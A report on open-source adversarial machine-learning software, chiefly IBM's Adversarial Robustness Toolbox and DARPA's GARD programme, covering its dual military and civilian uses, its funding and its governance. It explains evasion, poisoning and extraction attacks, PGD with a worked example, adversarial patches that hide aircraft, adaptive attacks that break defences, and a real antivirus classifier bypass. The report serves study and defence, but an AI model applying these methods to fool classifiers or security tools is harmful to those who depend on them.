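# Releasing open-source adversarial machine learning defence software that has military and offensive uses

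## What these libraries contain and why they are dual-use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make machine-learning models fail, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "aircraft". Small, deliberate changes to the input can make the output wrong. Researchers showed this for neural networks in the early 2010s and have since put their methods into software libraries that anyone can download.

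One of the largest of these libraries is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and the Linux Foundation's AI and data foundation now hosts. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. ART was developed partly under GARD, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and IBM later adapted part of it for testers at the US Department of Defense (DoD) under the name HEART. ART's stated purpose is defence, but it contains dozens of working attacks.

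### Four kinds of attack

The project page of IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts threats into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Evasion means changing the input to a trained model. For example, a printed pattern laid on a parked aircraft can stop a detector from spotting the plane in aerial photographs.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper that documents the library, gives the example of a street-sign model trained on tampered data. The model performs well on ordinary signs but reads a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign.

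Extraction means stealing a model by asking it questions. A competitor might send thousands of pictures to a company's paid recognition service, store the answers and train a copy on them. Inference attacks go after the privacy of the training data. Someone who holds a patient's record could probe a hospital's model to find out whether that record was among the examples it learned from, and so learn that the patient was treated there. (Engineers also use "inference" for the ordinary running of a model, which has nothing to do with this attack.)

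The US standards agency NIST uses a similar vocabulary in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which covers evasion, data poisoning and breaches of privacy. But *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 28 open-source tools and found that evasion made up 89.1 per cent of the attack types they support.

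### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore calculate how the output would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box methods in ART get around this by estimating the missing information from the probabilities the model returns. Another, HopSkipJump, needs only the final label. An attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target, which researchers call a transfer attack. HEART's *Glossary* notes that one advantage of this method is that the target's owner sees nothing while the attacker is preparing.

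When attackers lack access to a network, how much damage they can do depends on the substitute they use to prepare the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network, trained to resist attacks, classified 87.3 per cent of clean pictures correctly. A seven-step white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0 per cent. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent when the same attack was prepared on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0 per cent when it was prepared on a copy with ordinary training. Transferred attacks would probably do more damage to an ordinary network, because Mądry and colleagues also found that training against strong attacks makes transferred attacks less effective.

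### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be an image written as a list of pixel values, f the model and δ the change that the attacker adds. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

This version is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. The notation ‖δ‖ means the size of the change δ. Three measures of size are common: the number of pixels changed (L₀), the straight-line distance between the two images (L₂), and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). HEART's *Overview* of patch attacks points out that the problem would be trivial without a limit on size, because the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. It also says that these measures match human perception poorly and may not match what anyone can do in the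 physical world.

Many attacks turn the problem round. They fix a budget ε and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual yardstick in robustness testing, attacks this second form by repeating one update:

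xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by the step size α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
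5. Repeat for a set number of steps.

A made-up model that classifies two-pixel images shows the effect of each setting. Its score is the first pixel minus the second, minus 10, and it answers "aircraft" if the score is above zero. The original image is (120, 100), so its score is 10. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second raises the loss. The example uses ε = 8 and α = 2, and skips the random start for simplicity.

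| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 10 | aircraft |
| 1 | 118 | 102 | 6 | aircraft |
| 2 | 116 | 104 | 2 | aircraft |
| 3 | 114 | 106 | −2 | not aircraft |
| 4 | 112 | 108 | −6 | not aircraft |
| 5 | 112 | 108 | −6 | not aircraft |

At step 5 the update gives (110, 110), which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns the image to (112, 108). With ε = 4, the attack would stall at (116, 104) however long it ran. With ε = 8 but only two steps, it would also fail, and a careless tester would record the model as robust even though a third step would have succeeded. With a step size of 0.5, the attack would need ten steps to change the model's answer.

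A single step of 8, an older attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), would succeed here because the toy model is linear. In a real network the gradient changes as the image moves, so several short steps usually find worse errors than one long one. On the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1 per cent, seven PGD steps of size 2 reduced it to 50.0, and twenty reduced it to 45.8. Another public library, torchattacks, uses nearly the same settings by default (a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255), so a user gets a fairly strong attack without choosing any settings.

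Running an attack also takes little computing power. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent* guide records a test run in which PGD cut a small image classifier's accuracy on 1,000 images from 81.39 to 46.4 per cent. The run took just under an hour on an ordinary processor.

### Patches

PGD as described changes every pixel slightly, which suits an attacker who can edit the digital file. An attacker who can only alter the scene in front of the camera needs a different method, such as an adversarial patch, which is an evasion attack confined to one area of the image. The attacker can print the patch and place it on or near an object. Because the patch doesn't have to be invisible, the pixels inside it can be changed by any amount.

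Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the best-known version. They photographed a banana on a table, which an image classifier labelled "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. They then put a printed sticker beside it, and the label became "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. To make one patch work in many scenes, they optimised it over many scenes at once:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

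The operator A pastes patch p into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The resulting patch does not depend on a particular background. Brown and colleagues pointed out that one person could make a patch and share it online for other attackers to print and use.

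Their results also show the patch's limits. Against a phone application that they had not trained on, the patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They advised keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright. *AdvScene* (2026) measures such limits. It keeps a patch fixed once it is in place, then varies distance, viewing angle and camera position to map the conditions under which the patch still works. Success across a range of distances and angles is much stronger evidence that a patch works than success on a test image.

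The cases most relevant to military use involve object detectors, which locate objects as well as classify them. The HEART guide reproduces work by Lian and colleagues in which patches placed on parked aircraft, or just beside them, made a detector miss the planes. It also cites an altered roadside billboard that shifted a driving model's predicted steering angle by up to 17 degrees.

### Adaptive attacks

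A defended model calls for an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it. In a simple case from HEART, a defence rejects every answer in which the model's confidence is below 0.8. A stock attack may stop as soon as the label flips, at a confidence of perhaps 0.55, and the defence catches it. An attacker who knows the rule makes the attack continue until the confidence exceeds 0.8.

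The distinction matters because some defences only stop an attack from finding the damaging images, which still exist. If a defence scrambles the gradients, PGD has no useful direction to follow and fails, but a better method could still find those images. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is one reason why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing, describes tests with non-adaptive attacks as having "very limited utility".

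In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed how hard it is to test a defence properly. They defeated all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, though almost all had already undergone some adaptive testing by their inventors. They used existing techniques, relying on judgement to choose which part of each defence to attack, and concluded that such attacks could not be automated.

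*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenged that conclusion within a year. It treats the task as a search in which a program, given a model with unknown defences, looks through a space of possible attacks for the one that works best. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the program can only find attacks within the space its designers defined. Downloading a library like ART therefore gives attackers and honest testers the components of a strong attack, but they still have to fit those components to a particular defence.

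### The parts of ART

ART consists of model wrappers, attacks, defences (including detectors) and metrics, and the wrappers connect the other parts. A wrapper is code around a model that gives it a standard set of functions, whichever software the owner used to build it. Black-box attacks need only the function that returns predictions, while white-box attacks also need gradients. The version that Nicolae and colleagues describe could wrap models from nine machine-learning packages, as well as any Python function that returns predictions, including one that queries somebody else's online service.

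Each attack is a module that takes a wrapped model and some inputs and returns altered inputs. Because the module deals only with the wrapper, one implementation of an attack works on many different models. In a few lines of code, a tester can wrap a model, run the attack on a set of test images, and compare accuracy before and after. The current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists separate groups of modules for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

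The defences work at different points. Preprocessors clean the input, for example by compressing the image or reducing the number of shades a pixel can take, which may remove a small perturbation. Trainers change how the model learns, transformers turn an existing model into a more robust one, and postprocessors alter the output. Detectors are meant to flag suspicious data without changing the model. One detector for poisoning splits the training examples of each class into two clusters according to the activity they cause inside the network, because tampered examples tend to cause different activity from genuine examples with the same label.

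The libraries include metrics that measure how well a model resists attack. Empirical robustness, for instance, is the average size of the change a given attack needed to succeed, relative to the size of the input. Other metrics, such as CLEVER, estimate how large a change would have to be without running any particular attack.

ART's attack and defence modules are not fully separate. When the owner adds a preprocessing defence to a wrapped model, ART also computes gradients through the defence, or approximates them where the defence has no usable gradient. The attack modules therefore account for such defences by default, which is necessary for an honest evaluation but is also the first step in an adaptive attack.

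### Why a defence library contains attacks

The most obvious reason for a defence library to include attacks is testing. A claim that a model withstands evasion means little until somebody has tried to evade it, which is the reason Nicolae and colleagues give for including attacks.

Attacks are also an ingredient of the best-known defence. Adversarial training puts attacked examples into the training data, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

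minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training, so a program that solves it must run the attack repeatedly. Several detectors also need attacks, because they are trained on a mix of clean and attacked inputs.

The remaining reason is that shared implementations make results easier to compare. If every laboratory writes its own PGD code, a difference between two published results may come from a bug. HEART advises testers to rely on shared implementations for this reason, and Nicolae and colleagues ask researchers to report the version of ART they used.

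Evidence suggests that a library containing only weak or outdated attacks would not help developers build robust defences. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to resist FGSM but showed no resistance to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in later defences, where models trained against an attack that often failed did not withstand one that worked. Certified defences, some of which are included in ART, are a partial exception. They guarantee mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer, so nobody has to try every attack. But the guarantee covers only the kind of change it was derived for. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies against small changes in the L₂ sense, so its guarantee does not cover a patch, which is a larger change.

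### How much is attack and how much defence

Owotogbe and colleagues counted the attacks and defences in each of the 28 tools they studied. ART has 74 attacks and 37 defences. The table compares it with some of the other tools and includes totals added up from the full list.

| Tool | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfit | 82 | 0 |
| ART | 74 | 37 |
| Foolbox | 55 | 0 |
| Torchattacks | 34 | 0 |
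| AdverTorch | 30 | 7 |
| DeepRobust | 19 | 12 |
| CleverHans | 18 | 1 |
| DEEPSEC | 16 | 13 |
| All 28 tools | 585 | 116 |

Across the field, there are about five attack implementations for every defence, compared with two in ART. Fifteen of the 28 tools contain no defences, and they hold 304 of the 585 attacks. ART contains almost a third of the defences.

These totals count implementations, and the number of distinct methods is smaller. PGD appears in both ART and torchattacks, and ART's documentation lists it separately for different machine-learning packages. The totals also depend on the date and the way of counting. An older project page from LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI and data foundation, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules for ART. The ratio of attacks to defences is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

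A tool without defences is not necessarily a tool for attackers. Owotogbe and colleagues class most of the fifteen tools as software for evaluation alone, and a tester can measure a model without having defences in the same package. Still, the argument that these libraries should be released because they contain protective code fits ART much better than the field as a whole.

### Two senses of dual-use

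When people call this software dual-use, they may mean that the same code serves both defence and attack, or that it serves both civilian and military purposes. These senses are independent, so an argument that settles a question about one may not apply to the other.

ART's maintainers openly acknowledge that it serves both attack and defence. Its repository listing under LF AI's *Trusted AI* describes the library as being for "Red and Blue Teams", the security trade's names for those who play the attacker and those who defend. Outsiders sometimes stress the offensive use. The survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists ART, CleverHans and Foolbox among the frameworks that "researchers and hackers have developed" to assist attacks. This describes what the code can do and is not evidence that criminals use it.

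ART's defence modules are also dual-use in this sense, although the attack modules plainly help an attacker more directly. An adaptive attacker needs to know the defence, and a public library of defences lets the attacker practise against the actual code. Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code of all thirteen defences before they broke them.

The whole library is dual-use in the sense that it has both civilian and military applications. Its wrappers treat an image as an array of numbers, whether it shows a tumour or a tank. The OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* entry lists the library in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI that respects human rights, while the DoD has its own adaptation, HEART. Even a module with little offensive value, such as the one that compresses images before classification, could protect a hospital's scanner or a drone's target recognition.

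The aircraft patch is dual-use in both senses. An airport operator might use it to test whether a system that monitors parked planes is easy to fool, and an air force might run the same test on its own surveillance model. A smuggler could use it to try to hide a plane from the police, and an air force could try to hide its planes from an enemy's drones. That last use is an attack on the enemy's model, but it also serves the pilots as camouflage. All four uses could start from the same module in ART, with a different model in the wrapper and different photographs for training the patch.

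## Setting up development between government, universities and companies

A library like ART needs researchers who can devise attacks and defences, engineers who can make code from many laboratories work together, and testers with realistic data. Few organisations employ all of these people. IBM researchers started ART, and DARPA later paid IBM and several universities and other companies to extend it and build test tools around it.

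### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates ART's repository to March 2018, eleven months before DARPA asked for proposals for GARD. According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox began outside the programme as a way for academics to share code with each other. In version 1.0, released in 2019, IBM Research extended the library from deep learning to older kinds of machine learning, and from images to tables, which companies often use to store their data.

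DARPA then paid for part of ART's growth. Nathalie Baracaldo Angel, who managed AI security work at IBM, told VentureBeat that DARPA had funded the company to maintain and extend the library. She listed object detection, object tracking and audio among the additions. These are close to the tasks DARPA set GARD's teams. Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD had taken IBM's existing library and "made it better".

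In mid-2020, IBM donated ART to LF AI, along with one toolkit for detecting bias in models and another for explaining their decisions. Sources date the donation differently because it took several months. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, report that the foundation's technical committee voted on 18 June. The LF AI project page dates the move to July, and LF AI (2020) announced it on 22 September. ART entered as an "incubation" project, the foundation's category for young projects, and had "graduated" by 2023.

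A company can donate a library and still lead its development, as IBM apparently did with ART. TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation* reported that the donation gave the Linux Foundation control, but IBM Research later wrote that its own team still led development. By March 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 9,828 commits by 131 people, and its measure of how widely the work is spread implies that one person made about 31 per cent of them.

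### How DARPA designed GARD

Hava Siegelmann launched GARD in February 2019 as its first programme manager. Defences at the time stopped the attacks they were designed for but often failed against others. DARPA announced in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that GARD would develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, build defences against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed to measure them. Siegelmann suggested the immune system as inspiration, because it fights off an attack and remembers it for next time.

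DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out 48 months of work in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. DARPA wanted several teams to work on theory and defences and a single team to build the testbed. It wanted objective test results, so no organisation could win both kinds of contract. A company that sells a defence has a reason to test it leniently. DARPA recruited a government evaluator separately to design the test scenarios and run the evaluations.

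The tests were to get harder with each phase. Teams would begin with a single camera or microphone, move on to several sensors of the same kind, and finish with mixtures such as video and sound. Attackers would also get more access, from black-box in the second phase to white-box in the third. Every team developing defences had to work on still images and on audio or video, and each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world.

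DARPA excluded military systems and military datasets from GARD. It also ruled out inventing new attacks, so GARD's teams could work only with published ones. DARPA still paid for attack software, because the testbed team had to write working versions of the published attacks and adapt them where necessary, for example by turning an attack on a digital file into one that works in front of a camera.

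A rule like this makes honest testing harder, because a new defence may withstand every attack in the literature until somebody tailors one to it. But Tramèr and colleagues tailored their attacks using only known techniques, so good tests were still possible under the rule. GARD therefore needed testers who could combine and adjust published attacks, as well as a collection of attacks to run.

### Who built what

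Draper took over GARD shortly before the work began, when his predecessor left DARPA unexpectedly. He described the partnership in a 2023 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. GARD had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the research and wrote most of the algorithms that the programme supplied through ART. IBM, Two Six Technologies and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, did most of the testing and evaluation. Draper thought this division was natural, because universities look for new methods and rarely do formal testing, while large companies often have a department for it.

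| Partner | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| University teams | Most of the new algorithms, and research on theory |
| IBM | ART, including its maintenance and extension |
| Two Six Technologies | Armory, the testbed |
| MITRE | Datasets and test scenarios |
| Google Research | Teaching material and broken defences to practise on |
| Intel, with Georgia Tech | Research on defending object detectors |

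Draper described IBM's ART as the toolbox for developers and Armory as the one for testers. But Armory takes its attacks and its connections to models from ART, so IBM's engineers were working for both groups.

Some teams included both a company and a university. Intel, for example, held the DARPA contract as prime contractor for a four-year project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their first task was to make object detection more robust by checking whether a scene is coherent in space, time and meaning. If a detector identifies a lorry in one frame of a video and a bird in the same place in the next, it has probably made a mistake. A patch that fools the detector in a single frame may not produce consistent results across a sequence.

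### The release of December 2021

In December 2021, about halfway through the programme, DARPA published four sets of resources through one website and credited them to researchers at Two Six, IBM, MITRE, Google Research and the University of Chicago.

ART was the largest and the only one that existed before GARD. Armory tests a defence against known attacks in a fixed scenario, which the tester can then change and run again. This makes results repeatable, which matters because a defence may work well only in its inventor's laboratory.

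APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a dataset for studying physical patches that attack object detectors. Printing patches and photographing them in many settings is slow, and two laboratories that do it separately will produce different pictures. With a shared dataset, they can compare defences on the same images. Draper said it would help researchers check whether they were solving the problem they meant to solve.

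Google Research contributed a self-study course built around "test dummies", which are defences that represent a common idea and that Google's researchers know to be broken. A student attacks one, finds the fault and learns to recognise it elsewhere. The course helps with the shortage of skilled testers because it teaches the judgement that adaptive attacks require, but it also teaches that judgement to attackers.

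A team with a new defence for an object detector can use the four parts together. It can wrap the detector with ART, choose a scenario in Armory, test the defence on patches from APRICOT, and use what it learned from the dummies to look for weaknesses that the standard attacks missed. Without these shared tools, each university group would have to build its own before testing its first idea.

### Draper's case for openness

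Draper argued in the Open Source Initiative interview that the country would be left exposed if DARPA kept the tools for the armed forces and their contractors. In his example, an enemy learns to deceive privately owned self-driving cars, causes crashes all over a city and brings it to a standstill without attacking a military target. The companies that build such cars need the defences before an attack, and most of them would not have access to a tool that DARPA kept secret.

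Draper did not expect the market to produce these defences soon enough. Most AI products at the time did little damage when they failed, such as when a film service made a bad recommendation. He thought this was one reason why Silicon Valley had done so little defensive work. He compared the situation with the early internet, whose builders connected the world's computers before they thought about malicious users, leaving defenders trying to catch up ever since.

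Draper also wanted developers abroad to have the tools. Companies in allied countries buy and combine one another's software, so making American software secure achieves little if it has to work with insecure Canadian software. He added that open societies do well when individuals have power, and that open-source development therefore suits them.

He did not believe anyone would find a permanent defence. His most practical argument was that if developers everywhere use ART's interfaces, they can all quickly adopt a defence that one group writes against a new attack. This is a good reason for a common interface, but it applies to attacks as well. Someone who writes a new attack as an ART module can run it at once on any model that has an ART wrapper, including an attacker's copy of somebody else's model.

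When the tools came out, Draper told DARPA's press office that GARD was "taking a page from cryptography", a field that improves its products by letting everyone try to break them. The comparison supports open testing, but it fits less well after a defence is broken. Cryptographers can calculate roughly how much security a longer key adds, so when a cipher proves weak, its users can often move to a stronger one. Draper acknowledged in the interview that adversarial machine learning has nothing equivalent. When a researcher publishes a way to defeat the best available defence for image classifiers, the classifiers' owners may have nothing better to install.

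Draper also hoped to inform policy by releasing Armory openly, so that testers could measure how vulnerable a system is and how much accuracy its owner gives up for robustness. Regulators could then set requirements in proportion to the danger, and insurers could judge the risk of covering a self-driving car. Both need tests that do not rely on the manufacturer's own claims, and such tests are easier to arrange when the software is public.

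### What the research was meant to achieve, and what it did

DARPA set numerical targets for the defences in its DARPA call for proposals. They rest on four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- N, with no attack and no defence
- P, under attack with no defence
- B, under attack with an existing defence
- M, under attack with the new defence

DARPA combined them into two scores, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

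DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores, and a perfect defence scores 1. DIBD compares the gain from the new defence with the gain from an existing one, so a score above 1 is an improvement. DARPA named adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues as an example of an existing defence.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent of images right, an attack reduces this to 10 per cent, and an existing defence raises it to 34 per cent. A new defence that reaches 70 per cent has a DFOM of 60/80, or 0.75, and a DIBD of 60/24, or 2.5.

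| Phase | DFOM, all data | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The hypothetical defence passes the second phase for images but fails the third. To pass the third phase, it would need more than 86 per cent accuracy under attack, within four points of the classifier's accuracy without an attack.

Some of the DIBD targets depend more on the old defence than on the new one. DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless a defended model under attack is more accurate than an undefended model that is not under attack, so a DIBD of 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than 1 per cent of the lost accuracy. DARPA evidently assumed that existing defences for sound and video were close to useless. For images, the target of 3 requires the existing defence to recover less than a third. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry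 and colleagues kept 45.8 per cent accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. If an undefended network scored 95 per cent without an attack and zero under it, even a perfect new defence would have a DIBD of only about 2.1 relative to that network. GARD's tests were to use much larger and more varied image collections, where the old defence would probably do worse, making the target easier to reach.

DARPA also warned its teams about a simpler measure, N − M, the accuracy still missing after the defence is applied. Against a weak attack, this gap is small even if the defence does nothing. If an attack only reduces accuracy from 90 to 88 per cent, a defence that does nothing leaves a gap of just two points, but its DFOM score is zero. A defence can still get a high DFOM score against a weak attack and fail against a strong one, so the strength of the attacks in ART and Armory limits how informative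 any of these scores can be.

Public statements about the outcome are much less exact than the targets. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise added to data, but he gave no scores. DARPA's official programme page, *GARD*, lists the testbed, toolbox, dataset and teaching material as results, without any accuracy figures. "State of the art" is also a modest claim, because even the best defence in this field may fail often.

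Draper said in the Open Source Initiative interview that practice was ahead of theory, and that researchers still lacked a deep understanding of what the threats are and where their limits lie. GARD had funded mathematicians to work on this and they were publishing papers, but there was "still a long way to go". Siegelmann had said at the launch that machine learning must be made "incapable of being deceived". Four years later, her successor was promising the best defences currently known and a quick way to replace them. The tools are GARD's best-documented achievement, and they are useful even if GARD never produces a lasting defence, because testers can use them to find out which systems are too weak to trust.

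### Terms a sponsor has to settle

A government that wants to pay for a public software library has to decide who will own the code. Under the terms DARPA set for GARD, the contractors kept ownership and the government received rights to use what they wrote. DARPA wanted at least "government purpose rights", which let an agency use and change software and pass it to other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. If a company seeking a procurement contract failed to list the code it wanted to restrict, the government would assume "unlimited rights", which allow any use. Code that the company and the government had both paid for would normally carry government purpose rights for five years, then unlimited rights.

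These rights clauses matter less once the code is public, because ART's MIT licence already covers the DoD like everyone else. They still protect the government where a contractor keeps something back, such as a private module without which the public code is of little use. To reduce this risk, DARPA encouraged open-source terms throughout and said it expected the testbed to be open source. It also asked bidders who wanted to rely on proprietary software to explain how the government could still reach its goals, and to suggest alternatives. A sponsor that leaves such questions until the end of a project may find that it has paid for an incomplete tool.

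DARPA admitted foreign organisations to GARD as long as they complied with security rules and export-control law. Draper said that universities outside the United States could and did apply for funding, and IBM's developers included a team in Ireland. DARPA could hardly have built on ART without accepting foreign participation. The decision was easier because the programme handled no military data and DARPA expected researchers to be free to publish their work.

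Donating a library to a neutral foundation gives other companies some assurance that a rival will not change the terms to suit itself. It also means that the sponsor does not choose which other companies take part in the foundation. LF AI's slides for an October 2020 meeting of its technical committee, which included a presentation of ART, list contact addresses at IBM, Ericsson and Nokia and at the Chinese companies Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE (LF AI, 2020). The addresses do not show that these companies worked on ART, but a defence agency that funds code in such a foundation should expect to share the forum with companies its government distrusts. DARPA's influence over ART came from its contract with IBM and would end with that contract.

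The end date was part of the plan. Draper explained that DARPA enters a field, tries to create something that can sustain itself, and leaves. Its programme managers may also stay for no more than five years. In its 2019 call, DARPA therefore asked bidders how they would support their technology over its whole life. It required the testbed team to deliver software other organisations could use and to maintain a library of published attacks and GARD's defences.

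Draper said that after 2024 IBM would organise the community around ART and Two Six would organise the one around Armory. He hoped that academics, companies and other governments would join them, but did not say who would pay. Naming organisers in advance helps, but an organisation that maintained a library under contract has less reason to continue when the contract ends. A sponsor could reduce this risk by setting aside a small sum for maintenance after the research funding ends.

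### The budget

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to be over, according to DefenseScoop. The $10 million request was for the programme's last funded year, so multiplying it by the number of years would not give a reliable total. In 2019 DARPA said the size of each award would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available. Intel described its four-year project with Georgia Tech only as "multimillion-dollar".

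GARD was a small programme by DARPA's standards. The agency told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion in AI for national security since 2018 through its AI Next campaign. For fiscal 2025 the president requested another $310 million for the successor campaign, AI Forward, about 31 times GARD's request for the year before. GARD also benefited from work it did not fund, because IBM had already written the first versions of ART at its own expense and volunteers outside the programme contributed to it.

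### Other ways to divide the work

DARPA limited GARD to attacks that make a model behave incorrectly, which left out two of ART's four attack categories, extraction and inference. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, took up privacy separately. MeriTalk described IARPA's SAILS programme (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) as an effort to stop inference attacks, including the reconstruction of training data from a model's predictions. Another IARPA programme dealt with Trojans, the hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. GARD's teams could work on these too, so the agencies' responsibilities overlapped.

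Dividing research by type of attack lets each programme hire specialists, and IARPA's account of Trojans shows why they need different skills. Defending against a Trojan requires examining the model's internal logic and may also depend on securing everything used to train it, including crowdsourced data, whereas a patch on a parked aircraft raises neither problem. But a model's owner has to defend it against all these attacks at once, and a defence against one may not work against another. A common library such as ART helps by putting the results in one place, whichever agency paid for them.

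DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), presented in 2025, is meant to find out how vulnerable soldiers' AI systems are. GARD, by contrast, had studied general methods and avoided military systems. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA wrote that most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where researchers have complete control over the data.

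DARPA's answers to bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describe several groups of contractors that together form an "AI red team". Another group gives them details of unmanned ground vehicles and drones, both at the programme's launch and as the exercises are developed. DARPA promised the red team some equipment and advised bidders to budget for more. By contrast, GARD's university teams needed little beyond computers and public datasets.

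The information that makes SABER's tests realistic also makes their results harder to share. A paper on how to deceive image classifiers in general can be presented at a conference, but a report on how to deceive a particular army drone would show an enemy its weaknesses. A government can first run an open programme to develop the methods, then a closed one to try them on its own equipment. DARPA had something like this in mind while GARD was still running, when Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related programme would address the military's needs more specifically. GARD's own tools also went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which could adapt them while the public version stayed open.

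## Gathering evidence of misuse and of military use by others

Criminals and other armed forces can also use a public library that the DoD can adapt. It helps to sort the evidence of what they do with such tools into three grades of strength: demonstrated in a laboratory, demonstrated outdoors, and seen in a real attack. A researcher's test of a commercial product belongs in the first grade even if customers were using the product, because nobody attacked them.

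MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, uses a similar scale. It labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The July 2026 version gives the label Demonstrated to searching for published weaknesses in AI models, which includes looking for ready-made attack code.

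### The Cylance bypass

Cylance PROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify files as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 two researchers at the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past it. They had studied how the product extracted features from a file, and found that it relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased towards a particular game. When they added selected strings to the end of a malicious file, the product usually classified the file as harmless.

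Estimates of the attack's success rate differ. The researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, said it worked for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's warning to users, gives a rate of about 85 per cent and adds that Cylance got 50 per cent in its own tests. CERT considered the attack easy at either rate because an attacker could use it without rewriting the malware.

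Cylance heard of the problem on 18 July and sent out a patch on 21 July. CERT expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought the features left in the model would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

This was a laboratory demonstration against a real product, and CERT's notice reports no attack on a customer. The method also relied little on the kind of code in ART, since the researchers found the weakness by reverse-engineering the product, without computing gradients. CERT mentions ART only as part of the remedy, advising makers of security products to test them with CleverHans, Foolbox or ART.

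### Other recorded cases

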